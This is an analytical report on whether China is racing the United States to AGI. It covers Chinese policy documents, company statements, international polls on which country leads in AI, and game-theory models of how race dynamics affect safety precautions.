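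Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which implies that Trivium gives little weight to the 2017 wording. The LessWrong poster thought half a sentence in 140 pages was strangely little space for what might be the most important invention in history. But another participant pointed out that provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan, so even half a sentence could shift funding in a way that the 2017 document did not. Costigan thinks officials see AGI as a longer-term goal, because it is in the five-year plan but not in the work report, which covers a single year.

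Under the plan, the government will expand computing hubs, buy computing services from companies, and make compute cheaper for small firms. It will also study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Such a cluster could help train an AGI, but a feasibility study is a slow start for a country racing to build one, given that American companies already had clusters of 100,000 chips in early 2025. The government's attention is also divided among AI, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces, as Business Standard's *Beyond AI* notes.

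Ministries and Party bodies issued more detailed policies in the autumn of 2026:

- **September.** The industry ministry and the state planning commission published a plan for electronics and information technology. They want revenue in these industries to pass 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and the supply of computing power to rise substantially, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Planul pe 5 ani al Chinei privind AI și cipurile* ("China's five-year plan on AI and chips").
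- **Early October.** The Party and the cabinet promised breakthroughs in AI theory and core technologies. They also warned officials against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and said that they would hold those responsible for major losses from blind investment to account, as The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports.
- **Late October.** The industry ministry announced "AI Plus Software". By 2028 it wants AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies, along with 100 flagship AI agent applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

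Chinese officials have set targets for software companies, agent applications and the size of the AI economy, but not for AGI. The October warning about blind investment also gives officials who might lose their jobs over a failed project a reason not to risk a province's budget on AGI. Officials have promised to support research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave, according to Pogled.info's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* ("The core sector of China's AI industry"). This is weak evidence that China is pursuing AGI, since a government might fund such research if it thought larger language models would not be enough to reach it.

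### Local programmes and company ambitions

City and provincial governments use the term much more readily. The most serious example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city set up in 2020 with support from national ministries. Its founder, Song-Chun Zhu, returned from the University of California, Los Angeles to run it. His task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which seems to go beyond improving chatbots. In 2023 the city government promised to fund large models, pool computing power and explore "new paths" towards 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence). The national plan of 2026 uses nearly the same phrase, which suggests that the national government adopted the idea from Beijing's city government.

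Other local governments use the term "general AI" more loosely. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for "general AI" and helped to run a national competition that attracted more than 300 teams, some of which could win subsidies if they moved there. Inner Mongolia, which has cheap land and many data centres, held its own contest for more than 120 companies. Shanghai's April 2025 programme covers five subfields, including robots and AI for science. ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the details of local AGI policies are mostly about applications such as healthcare, city management and self-driving cars. Provinces that want investment have a reason to use a fashionable term, so the number of these programmes is weaker evidence of China's aims than the content of BIGAI's programme.

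The heads of several Chinese companies are much clearer about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Tang Jie has said that Zhipu must plan for AGI and aims to lead the world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

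Other Chinese executives disagree. Robin Li of Baidu said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to reach it, and investor Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI has retreated from building its own foundation models. Brookings describes Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks about AGI less than Silicon Valley does. Both groups could be sincere, but a company's spending indicates how far it can act on its beliefs. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone made $77.8 billion in capital investments in 2024.

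A company can also want to build AGI without wanting to beat the Americans to it. Of these four leaders, only Tang described his goal as leading the world. The state may not share the companies' ambitions either. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina forum that the government does not tell companies which models to build. It shapes their choices through subsidies and purchasing rules, which favour domestic chips. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips partly because government customers had come to expect it. Those chips are currently slower, so the state's help may be delaying the companies that most want AGI.

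### The case that Beijing is not racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in The Wire China that the race is between American companies and that China's leaders have never made AGI a national priority. They say most of China's influential policy advisers see current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. The leaders want AI to raise productivity so that the economy can depend less on cheap exports. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, similarly sums up the strategy as self-reliance, diffusion and a lot of hype.

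This reading also explains why a race to AGI makes more sense to people in San Francisco and Washington, where many expect that whoever first gets AI to improve itself will have an advantage. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes how that belief shapes the way Americans talk about China, and adds that China does not currently seem close to automating AI research. People who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, have much less reason to care about being first.

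Official statements and behaviour offer some support for the view that China is not racing to AGI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science commission, said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Baidu unveiled its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then had to wait months for regulators to write their rules and license it. Governments in a hurry don't usually hold back products this way, although delaying a product's release need not slow the research behind it.

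The best evidence is about chips. By one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood idle. The Believer replies that export controls are to blame, and that China would build big clusters if it had good enough chips. That was a reasonable answer in early 2025, but it has become harder to defend because Washington now allows sales of Nvidia's H200, and Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chip industry.

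A government that expected AGI within two or three years and badly wanted to build it first would presumably take every good chip it could get. Turning some down means giving up computing power, so it is better evidence of China's priorities than a speech. China may value independence over speed, or it may expect a long race and not want to depend on a rival's chips. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence against a rush to AGI than against any interest in it.

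### The case that it is

Jamestown mainly argues that Beijing can pursue both AGI and adoption, because sales and public approval from everyday AI help fund research, and better models are easier to sell. If this is right, a long list of AI Plus targets is not evidence either way about whether the government also wants AGI. The reasoning is sound, but it only removes an objection to the claim that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Jamestown's positive evidence for that claim is mainly BIGAI, the other local programmes and the phrases in national documents.

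Some Chinese experts take AGI seriously. Gao Wen, who heads the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI". Wasil and Durgin quote computer scientists at Peking University who warned that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. As The Believer argues, people who fear AGI must think it possible, but fear of a technology is at least as good a reason to slow down as to hurry. Wasil and Durgin also looked for statements about extreme risks, so their examples don't show how common such views are.

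Official texts may understate China's aims. The Believer dismisses Ding's remark as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. That may be right, but if both talk and silence about AGI count as signs of racing, nothing officials say could be evidence against it. Spending on the scale required is harder to hide, because a cluster of several hundred thousand chips needs a power supply that is visible in satellite images.

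The claim that policy could change fast is easier to defend. Liang met both the premier and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough. In August 2026, CNAS analysed China's approach in four different ways and found it mixed, with AGI becoming a higher priority but not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, "at least not yet". The October guidelines also include a promise to use the "new nationwide system", the Party's name for state-led mobilisation of companies and laboratories, although they apply it to "landmark products" in general.

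In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, but said it would reconsider if it saw both a radical concentration of resources and a new tone in public statements. The tone has shifted a little since then, but no such concentration of resources is publicly visible. Until one is, the first reading describes the central government better. China could still be first, because DeepSeek or Alibaba might build AGI while the ministries focus on agent applications.

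### How American intentions look from China

Chinese officials describe the contest with America more harshly at home than at summits. The first chapter of the five-year plan includes a warning that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats". The passage names no country, but Beijing usually uses this language to describe American behaviour. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in the DigiChina forum that the plan is full of military metaphors and talk of "fierce international competition". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI was a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers, with dangers ranging from ideological manipulation to cyberattacks.

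These statements are about power and AI in general. Chip restrictions have affected Chinese policy more than any other American action. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same forum that Beijing drafted its previous five-year plan before the big export controls of 2022 to 2025, and that the new plan is much more concerned with security and self-reliance. When Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This suggests that Chinese officials worry mostly that America wants to hold China back, and less about an American AGI.

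Chinese leaders take a much warmer tone when Americans are present. Xi said at the White House on 24 September that China and the US were major AI powers with a responsibility to develop and control the technology well. 張 (2026) reports in *王毅：中美作為AI第一梯隊國家 有能力發展和管控AI* ("Wang Yi: China and the US, as first-tier AI countries, are able to develop and control AI") that Xi's foreign minister, Wang Yi, repeated this a month later. In Shenzhen in November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

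The US and Chinese governments use different terms for the technology. After the September summit, the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American expression and would look for common ground, according to the headline of CRI's *외교부 대변인, 인공지능 문제 관련 기자 질문에 답변* (2026) ("Foreign ministry spokesperson answers reporters' questions on AI"). It calls the new talks the China–US AI dialogue. A month later, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that AI should enter "real settings" and solve practical problems, and that every country's digital sovereignty deserved respect, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) ("Beijing welcomes more countries to explore cooperation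 on AI capacity-building").

Specialists outside the government also tend to describe American AI as a problem of dominance. Pan Jingyu, who directs a Chinese centre for AI cooperation with other Asian countries, said that cheap, open Chinese models had challenged the power of a few technology giants and given poorer countries new options, according to Global Times' *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (2026). Global Times is a Party newspaper, so the opposite view would be surprising there. In *2026*, the translator David Cowhig lists a more philosophical Chinese example, a Marxist critique of accelerationism (the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible).

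Chinese officials who suspect that America is racing can find plenty of support in American sources. The White House's AI plan has the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". CNAS, which is independent of the government, recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Beijing has published nothing comparable about AGI, so Chinese officials have better evidence that Washington is racing than American officials have that Beijing is.

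## Public opinion on which country leads

Many people think China is ahead of the United States in AI, even though the most capable models are American. When Pew asked Americans in June 2026, three times as many named China as the United States. Public First, a British polling company, found China ahead in 11 of the 15 countries it surveyed, but about half of its American respondents put the United States ahead, the opposite of Pew's result. Most of these questions were about who leads now. In February 2026 Public First also asked who would build the first superintelligent AI, and people in four countries allied to the United States tended to choose China.

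### What Americans told Pew and RAND

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June 2026 and asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI (*Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Respondents could choose either country, say the two were about equally advanced, or say they were not sure.

| Group | US more advanced | About equal | China more advanced | Not sure |
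|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Chatbot users | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Non-users | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

More people chose China than the United States in every group, but only 36% chose China, and almost as many were unsure. Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China, but users were more likely to name the United States and less likely to be unsure.

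Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Overall, 43% called it extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too important or not at all important. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the younger group, 36% thought leadership unimportant.

Republicans cared more than Democrats about America leading (54% compared with 34%), although they were less likely to think China was ahead. This suggests that the desire for America to lead doesn't come mainly from a belief that it has fallen behind. Pew's question didn't mention any downsides, such as weaker safety rules or higher electricity bills, so it is a poor guide to how hard people want the government to race.

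A year earlier, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% gave it a 10 and 72% gave it at least a 6. When asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, 38% chose 10 and 72% chose at least 6. RAND concluded that the public strongly agrees with the White House that AI is a contest America must win.

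The gap between Pew's 43% and RAND's 72% comes mostly from which answers each organisation counted as support. Pew's total rises to 77% if "somewhat important" is included. The scales are too different to show whether Americans' interest in leadership changed between the two surveys.

### What Public First found in 15 countries

Public First's larger poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists the countries, which do not include China. The United States came out ahead in Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. China came out ahead in the other 11: Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore and South Africa.

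Press accounts differ on how large these leads were. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries put China ahead. That can't be right, going by the country figures in Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*:

| Country | US ahead | China ahead | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% |
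| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |

(The last column is the remainder. For the United States, it consists entirely of people who said "don't know".)

China therefore had the largest share, but less than half, in at least four of the 11 countries. The confusion may have come from ignoring undecided respondents, since 63% of the British respondents who named either country chose China. In the Politico article *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Dahlkamp (2026) says more carefully that respondents in the 11 countries see China as the leader. He does report majorities for the United States in Japan, India and Vietnam, so opinion may be less divided in countries that see the United States as the leader than in those that see China as the leader. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was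 dominant.

Public First also asked whose models people trust, and China did less well. According to The Next Web, people trusted models from their own country most. Japan came next, although it has no model near the frontier, and the United States was just behind. China attracted both strong trust and strong distrust. Nineteen per cent of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American model, but most people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway.

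In a separate survey of 12 countries between February and May 2026, Pew Research Center measured trust in governments to regulate AI, which is different from trust in a country's models. *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports that a median of 43% of people trusted China, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the European Union. The Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than both of the others. Most of the countries were middle-income, and people in such countries tend to like China more than people in rich ones do.

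Of the public polls, an earlier one by Public First most closely addresses who will reach AGI first. Public First surveyed 10,289 adults online in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany from 6 to 9 February 2026. Politico's account, *Poll* (2026), reports that the largest group of respondents in each of the four US allies thought China was more likely to develop the first superintelligent AI. Most Americans still considered American technology superior to Chinese technology, including in AI.

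### Why two polls of Americans disagree

Dahlkamp reported Public First's results on 15 June, and Pew published its own on 23 July. In those five weeks, the share of Americans who put their country ahead apparently fell from 51% to 12%, while the share who put China ahead rose from 24% to 36%. Random sampling error in polls of this size is only a few points, so it can't explain the 39-point gap.

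The polls' different answer options probably don't explain the whole gap between their results. Pew offered "about equally advanced", and 18% chose it. Public First's three reported answers add up to 100%, so it either didn't offer that option or counted those answers elsewhere. People who would have called it a tie had to pick a country or say they didn't know. Even if everyone in Pew's tied group had picked the United States, China would still have led by 36% to 30%. Pew's "not sure" group was also 8 points larger than Public First's. Moving those 8 points to the United States would bring it to 38%, still 13 points short of Public First's figure. The remaining 13 points would have to come almost entirely from people who told Pew that China was ahead, and removing an option they didn't choose gives them little reason to change their answer.

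Public First ran its February poll online. If it did the same for the larger one, it may have reached too many people who use a lot of technology. Pew's results suggest that this matters very little. Only 16% of its chatbot users put the United States ahead, so a sample of only chatbot users would still have favoured China. So would a sample of only men or only Republicans. Some smaller group, such as Republican men who use chatbots every day, might be more confident in America, but such a group seems unlikely to be large enough to produce 51%.

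Pew's survey began a week after Politico reported Public First's results, so opinion had little time to change between the two polls. Kimi K3, which alarmed many Americans, came out after both. In June, Donald Trump was telling Americans that the United States was ahead "by a lot", which should have made them more likely to think it was leading.

The remaining possible explanations for the difference between the two polls are the wording of the question and the questions that came before it. Pew asked which country was more advanced at developing AI. Press accounts variously describe Public First's question as asking which country is "leading", which is ahead in "capability and innovation", or which is the "dominant AI superpower". A respondent could reasonably think that China has the more advanced technology but that America is dominant because it has the richest companies.

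Another poll shows that a change of wording can reverse the result. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) surveyed 1,068 American adult citizens from 18 to 22 May. They put China ahead of the United States as "more advanced scientifically" by 33% to 29%, a gap within the margin of error, but put the United States ahead as "more powerful economically" by 36% to 27%. The swing between the two questions was 13 points, compared with 51 points between Pew and Public First, so such wording differences could explain part of that larger gap, but probably not all of it.

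Earlier questions in the surveys may also have affected the answers. Public First asked about trust in American models and the use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If those questions came first, they would have reminded people of American products just before they were asked who was ahead. In Pew's published list, the preceding question was whether AI would increase the gap between rich and poor countries, which is less likely to favour either side.

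Public First's full questionnaire would show the exact wording, whether respondents saw a "tied" option, and which questions they had just answered, but not how much each of these affected the results. To measure that, a pollster would have to give the two versions to random halves of the same sample. Until someone does, Pew's result is safer to cite on which country has the better technology, because its wording is clear and it let people say that the countries were equal.

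YouGov also asked about AI directly, having people rate each country's AI research separately as better or worse than average. For both China and the United States, 48% chose better than average or the best in the world, though twice as many called the United States the best (12% against 6%). The three polls, taken within about six weeks, therefore show a large Chinese lead, a large American lead and a tie.

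### Whether opinion has shifted, and opinion in China

News reports on Public First's poll describe a shift in opinion towards China. Dahlkamp writes that people in allied countries "increasingly" see China as the leader, but the yearly figures in his article are about how Americans expect AI to affect society. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who thought AI would make society better fell from 39% to 31%, and the share who thought it would make society worse rose from 34% to 40%. These figures don't show whether opinion on which country leads has changed.

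Pew Research Center's 2025 and 2026 polls on regulation also don't establish a trend, because they covered different sets of countries. In *How People Around the World View AI*, the 2025 survey of 25 countries, people tended to trust the EU most to regulate AI, then the United States, then China. China came first in the 2026 poll.

Changes in people's general opinion of the United States and China are better documented. In 2023, 57% of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States and 14% had a favourable view of China. By 2026, 33% viewed the United States favourably and 44% viewed China favourably, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026). Pew found similar reversals in several other countries. If people's general opinion of a country affects how they rate its AI, belief in a Chinese lead has probably grown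 too.

Public opinion in China is the biggest gap in the evidence, since Public First and Pew both left the country out of the international surveys described here. Surveys that do include it, such as those summarised in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), measure how people feel about AI products rather than which country they think leads. Chinese respondents are among the most positive in the world, but that doesn't show that they think China is winning, because people in Indonesia are just as enthusiastic without expecting their own country to develop AGI. It isn't safe to assume that most people in China would name their own country, as Americans did in Public First's poll, because only 12% of Americans did so in Pew's.

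### How the public compares with experts and measurements

Pew asked about the present, so the answers can be checked. American models have been ahead throughout, by about seven months on average. If "more advanced" means having the most capable models, the 36% who chose China were wrong. The 18% who called it a tie have a better case, since some indexes put the two countries within a few per cent of each other. A respondent thinking of robots or the number of important research papers could defend choosing China.

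Experts are more likely than the public to put the United States ahead, but most surveys of experts did not ask which country is ahead today. Respondents to the digital-minds survey favoured the United States, and the Atlantic Council's strategists were almost evenly divided, but neither result is directly comparable with a poll that asked that question.

Public First's February question is a closer match because it was about the future. The largest group of British respondents expected China to build the first superintelligence, whereas Alibaba's Lin Junyang gave a Chinese company only a 20% chance of leading the world within five years. Although Lin was not talking about superintelligence, he was more doubtful about China's chances than many people in countries competing with it.

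### Why so many people name China

**General opinion of each country** is the explanation with the most evidence outside the United States. Pew's 36-country survey included every foreign country in Public First's poll except Vietnam. People viewed the United States more favourably than China in only six of the 36. Two of those six were Japan and India, which also put America ahead in AI. Of the 11 countries that named China, at most two can have preferred the United States. Vietnam fits too in that, like Japan and India, it has a long-running territorial dispute with China.

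This comparison uses country averages, so it can't show that liking China causes people to rate its AI highly. People may instead come to admire China because of its technology. Pew did find a related link among individuals in all 12 countries. In Peru, for example, 57% of people with a positive view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26% of those with a negative view. But people can trust a government to regulate AI sensibly without thinking that its companies are ahead.

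Americans' general views of the two countries do little to explain what they told Pew. In YouGov's poll, 54% of Americans called China unfriendly or an enemy. They also rated the United States higher on nine of ten comparisons, by wide margins on freedom, military power and quality of life. The two countries were almost level on which was better positioned for the future, and China led only on science. Americans are therefore not simply pessimistic about their own country, and many seem to think that China is good at technology but an unpleasant place.

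RAND similarly found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, after accounting for age, sex and education, but were hardly more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND infers that the worry about a Chinese lead comes from attitudes to China in general. This is reasonable, but RAND did not test it by measuring those attitudes directly.

The Next Web suggests that the public has absorbed headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models. In Global Times' *Pew survey shows Americans see China as more advanced on AI than US*, the Beijing academic Liu Wei credits social media, which shows foreigners how Chinese factories and cities use AI, and the release of large open-weight models. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Liu nor The Next Web tests them, for example by comparing people who had seen this news with people who hadn't. Global Times also has an obvious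 interest in reporting that foreigners admire China's achievements.

American politicians often warn that China is catching up, which might persuade voters that it already has. But Trump's claims that America leads have had little visible effect. He said in June that America was well ahead, but only 17% of Republicans agreed when Pew asked later that month. Seth and Quaggin report in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* that he repeated that America was leading on the day Pew published its results.

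If people judged countries by the chatbots they use, America should rank first by a wide margin. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 29% of people on average trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Google's Gemini. Fewer than 10% trusted most brands outside the top four, largely because few people had heard of them. In a 2025 survey by the University of South Carolina, 83% of Americans who used AI used ChatGPT, and DeepSeek's launch had little effect on that share. But DeepSeek briefly topped the American app charts, so people may remember it as a shock even if they never used it again.

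Pew's results on chatbot use also count against this explanation. Chatbot users had more experience of American products than non-users did, but were just as likely to think China was ahead. Pew didn't separate people who used Chinese chatbots from those who used American ones, which would have been a better test.

**Robots and other hardware.** People may be judging AI by physical products. China leads in robotics and batteries and makes many of the world's electric cars, and a video of a humanoid robot is easier to remember than a benchmark score. Politico's article on the February poll mentions these industries when discussing why allied publics think China is winning the technology race, but gives no evidence that they affected people's answers about AI. Pew's wording left respondents to decide what "developing artificial intelligence" covered. A follow-up question asking which company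 or product they had in mind would be an easy way to find out whether they were thinking of robots.

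## Models and experiments on how belief in a race changes choices

A belief about who is ahead in AI can change what people do even if it is wrong. Game theorists have built several models of how this might happen. In the simplest, a developer that can see how far along its rivals are takes more risks when one of them is close than when it has a comfortable lead. Experimental evidence is much scarcer and comes from surveys and war games in which nobody faced real consequences.

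### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model that later researchers have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and the race ends.

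A team gets 1 point if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

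Suppose two teams compete, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. The first team has a capability of 1.2 and wins in every row of this table, but the safety level it chooses depends entirely on what it knows.

| What the teams know | First team's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 100% | 0% |
| Only their own | 60% | 40% |
| Both, and the rival's is 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
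| Both, and the rival's is 0.2 | 100% | 0% |

In the first row, each team thinks it has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one point riskier. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to cut safety.

In the third row, the rival could score 0.9 by abandoning all precautions. The leader has to match that, which leaves it only 0.3 for safety. In the last row, the leader can take every precaution and still tie with a rival that takes none, which is just enough to stay ahead in the model. The leader's capability is the same in all four rows.

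Lower enmity makes the close race less dangerous. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 60% instead of 30%. The rival could overtake it only by choosing a safety level below 30%, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.3 points on average. The rival does better by letting the leader win, which gives it half a point 60% of the time, or 0.3 points on average.

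These examples use particular capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk over all possible capabilities. For two teams, they produce these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

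The risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about capabilities. Knowing its own capability adds risk because a team that learns it is weak has to skip precautions to have any chance of winning. Knowing the rival's capability makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and the bottom row shows that the second effect can be larger when enmity is low. A higher maximum capability reduces the risk throughout, because winning then depends more on skill and less on skipping precautions.

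Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the three risks are 60%, 67% and 67%. The danger of an AGI race therefore depends heavily on whether the players are two countries or a larger number of companies. American companies also compete with each other, and better relations between Washington and Beijing wouldn't remove that pressure.

### When luck matters

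In Armstrong's model the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model for two competing states. A state whose score is higher by an amount *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. Armstrong's model is the case in which decisiveness is infinite.

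More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners then greatly improves a state's chance of winning. If the result is mostly luck, a state that skips precautions takes on extra risk but barely improves its chances.

In both models, states are safest, or at least no worse off, when they don't know even their own capability. The models differ on whether states that know their own capability are safer if they also learn each other's. Armstrong and colleagues find that this makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high and capability matters a lot. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same in highly decisive races, but they find that it makes less decisive races safer. In an example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the effect switches from safer to more dangerous as decisiveness rises past about 6.

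The reason is that luck affects the two kinds of race differently. When two states can see that they are level, each is tempted to cut corners only because a small advantage would probably be enough to win. Once luck makes that advantage less decisive, both quickly become more careful. When states can't see each other's positions, most of the danger comes from weak states that gamble because they fear being behind, and a little luck changes their reasoning much less.

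Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and research became faster and more secret. The United States went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

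South Africa is their example of secrecy preventing a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, but its rivals didn't know how far it had got, so they had no reason to hurry. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, so they sped up a delayed programme and launched their own satellite four months later.

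These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to measure. South Africa's neighbours might not have raced even if they had known, since few had the means.

It is also hard to say how decisive the race to AGI is. If a larger version of today's models will be enough, the race is decisive, because compute should predict the winner fairly well. If AGI needs a new discovery, luck will matter more, and publishing accurate measurements of both countries' models should make the race safer. The measurements need to be accurate because a state that overestimates its rival may take risks it would otherwise have avoided, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note from earlier work.

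Two of the model's extensions seem particularly relevant to AI. In the first, the loser's system can cause a disaster too. This makes both states less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If enmity is 1, neither state knows its capability, and the two systems are equally dangerous, both states choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's system could cause a disaster (unless they would have taken full precautions in that case). In the second extension, autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to be less careful.

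### Whether a huge risk would stop the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model of a race in which players deploy early, however large the possible catastrophe. Economists usually find that firms postpone an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very costly, but in a race where the winner gains a lot, waiting might mean coming second.

Suppose a government thinks that its rival will soon deploy a system with a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that its own system would carry the same risk. If it waits, it still faces the 20% risk and also loses the race. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this choice, because the risk is the same either way. This holds only if the government believes that the rival will go ahead regardless. If there is a fair chance that the rival would also wait, then waiting could prevent the catastrophe,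 and its size matters again.

Other models suggest that a country that is behind may be more cautious than this. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap between competitors reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. This is a problem for using Armstrong's model to argue that the United States should get as far ahead as possible.

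The result also depends on who suffers from an accident. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which developers must complete a number of steps. Safe developers spend more and move more slowly, but the risk falls only on unsafe ones, so a cautious developer could win because a reckless rival had ruined itself. Assigning the risk this way reasonably describes a company bankrupted by its own faulty product, but not a superintelligence that escaped human control, which would endanger the cautious developer too.

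### The security dilemma

In the models so far, the players know that they are racing. Two governments can also end up in a race that neither wants. This can happen through a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second country responds, and the first treats the response as proof that it was right to worry.

American chip controls could work this way. Washington can describe them as a defensive measure to keep advanced AI from a rival's army. Chinese officials tend to see them as an attempt to hold their country back, and have put more effort into making chips at home. An American official who already believes in a race can then cite China's chip programme as evidence of one.

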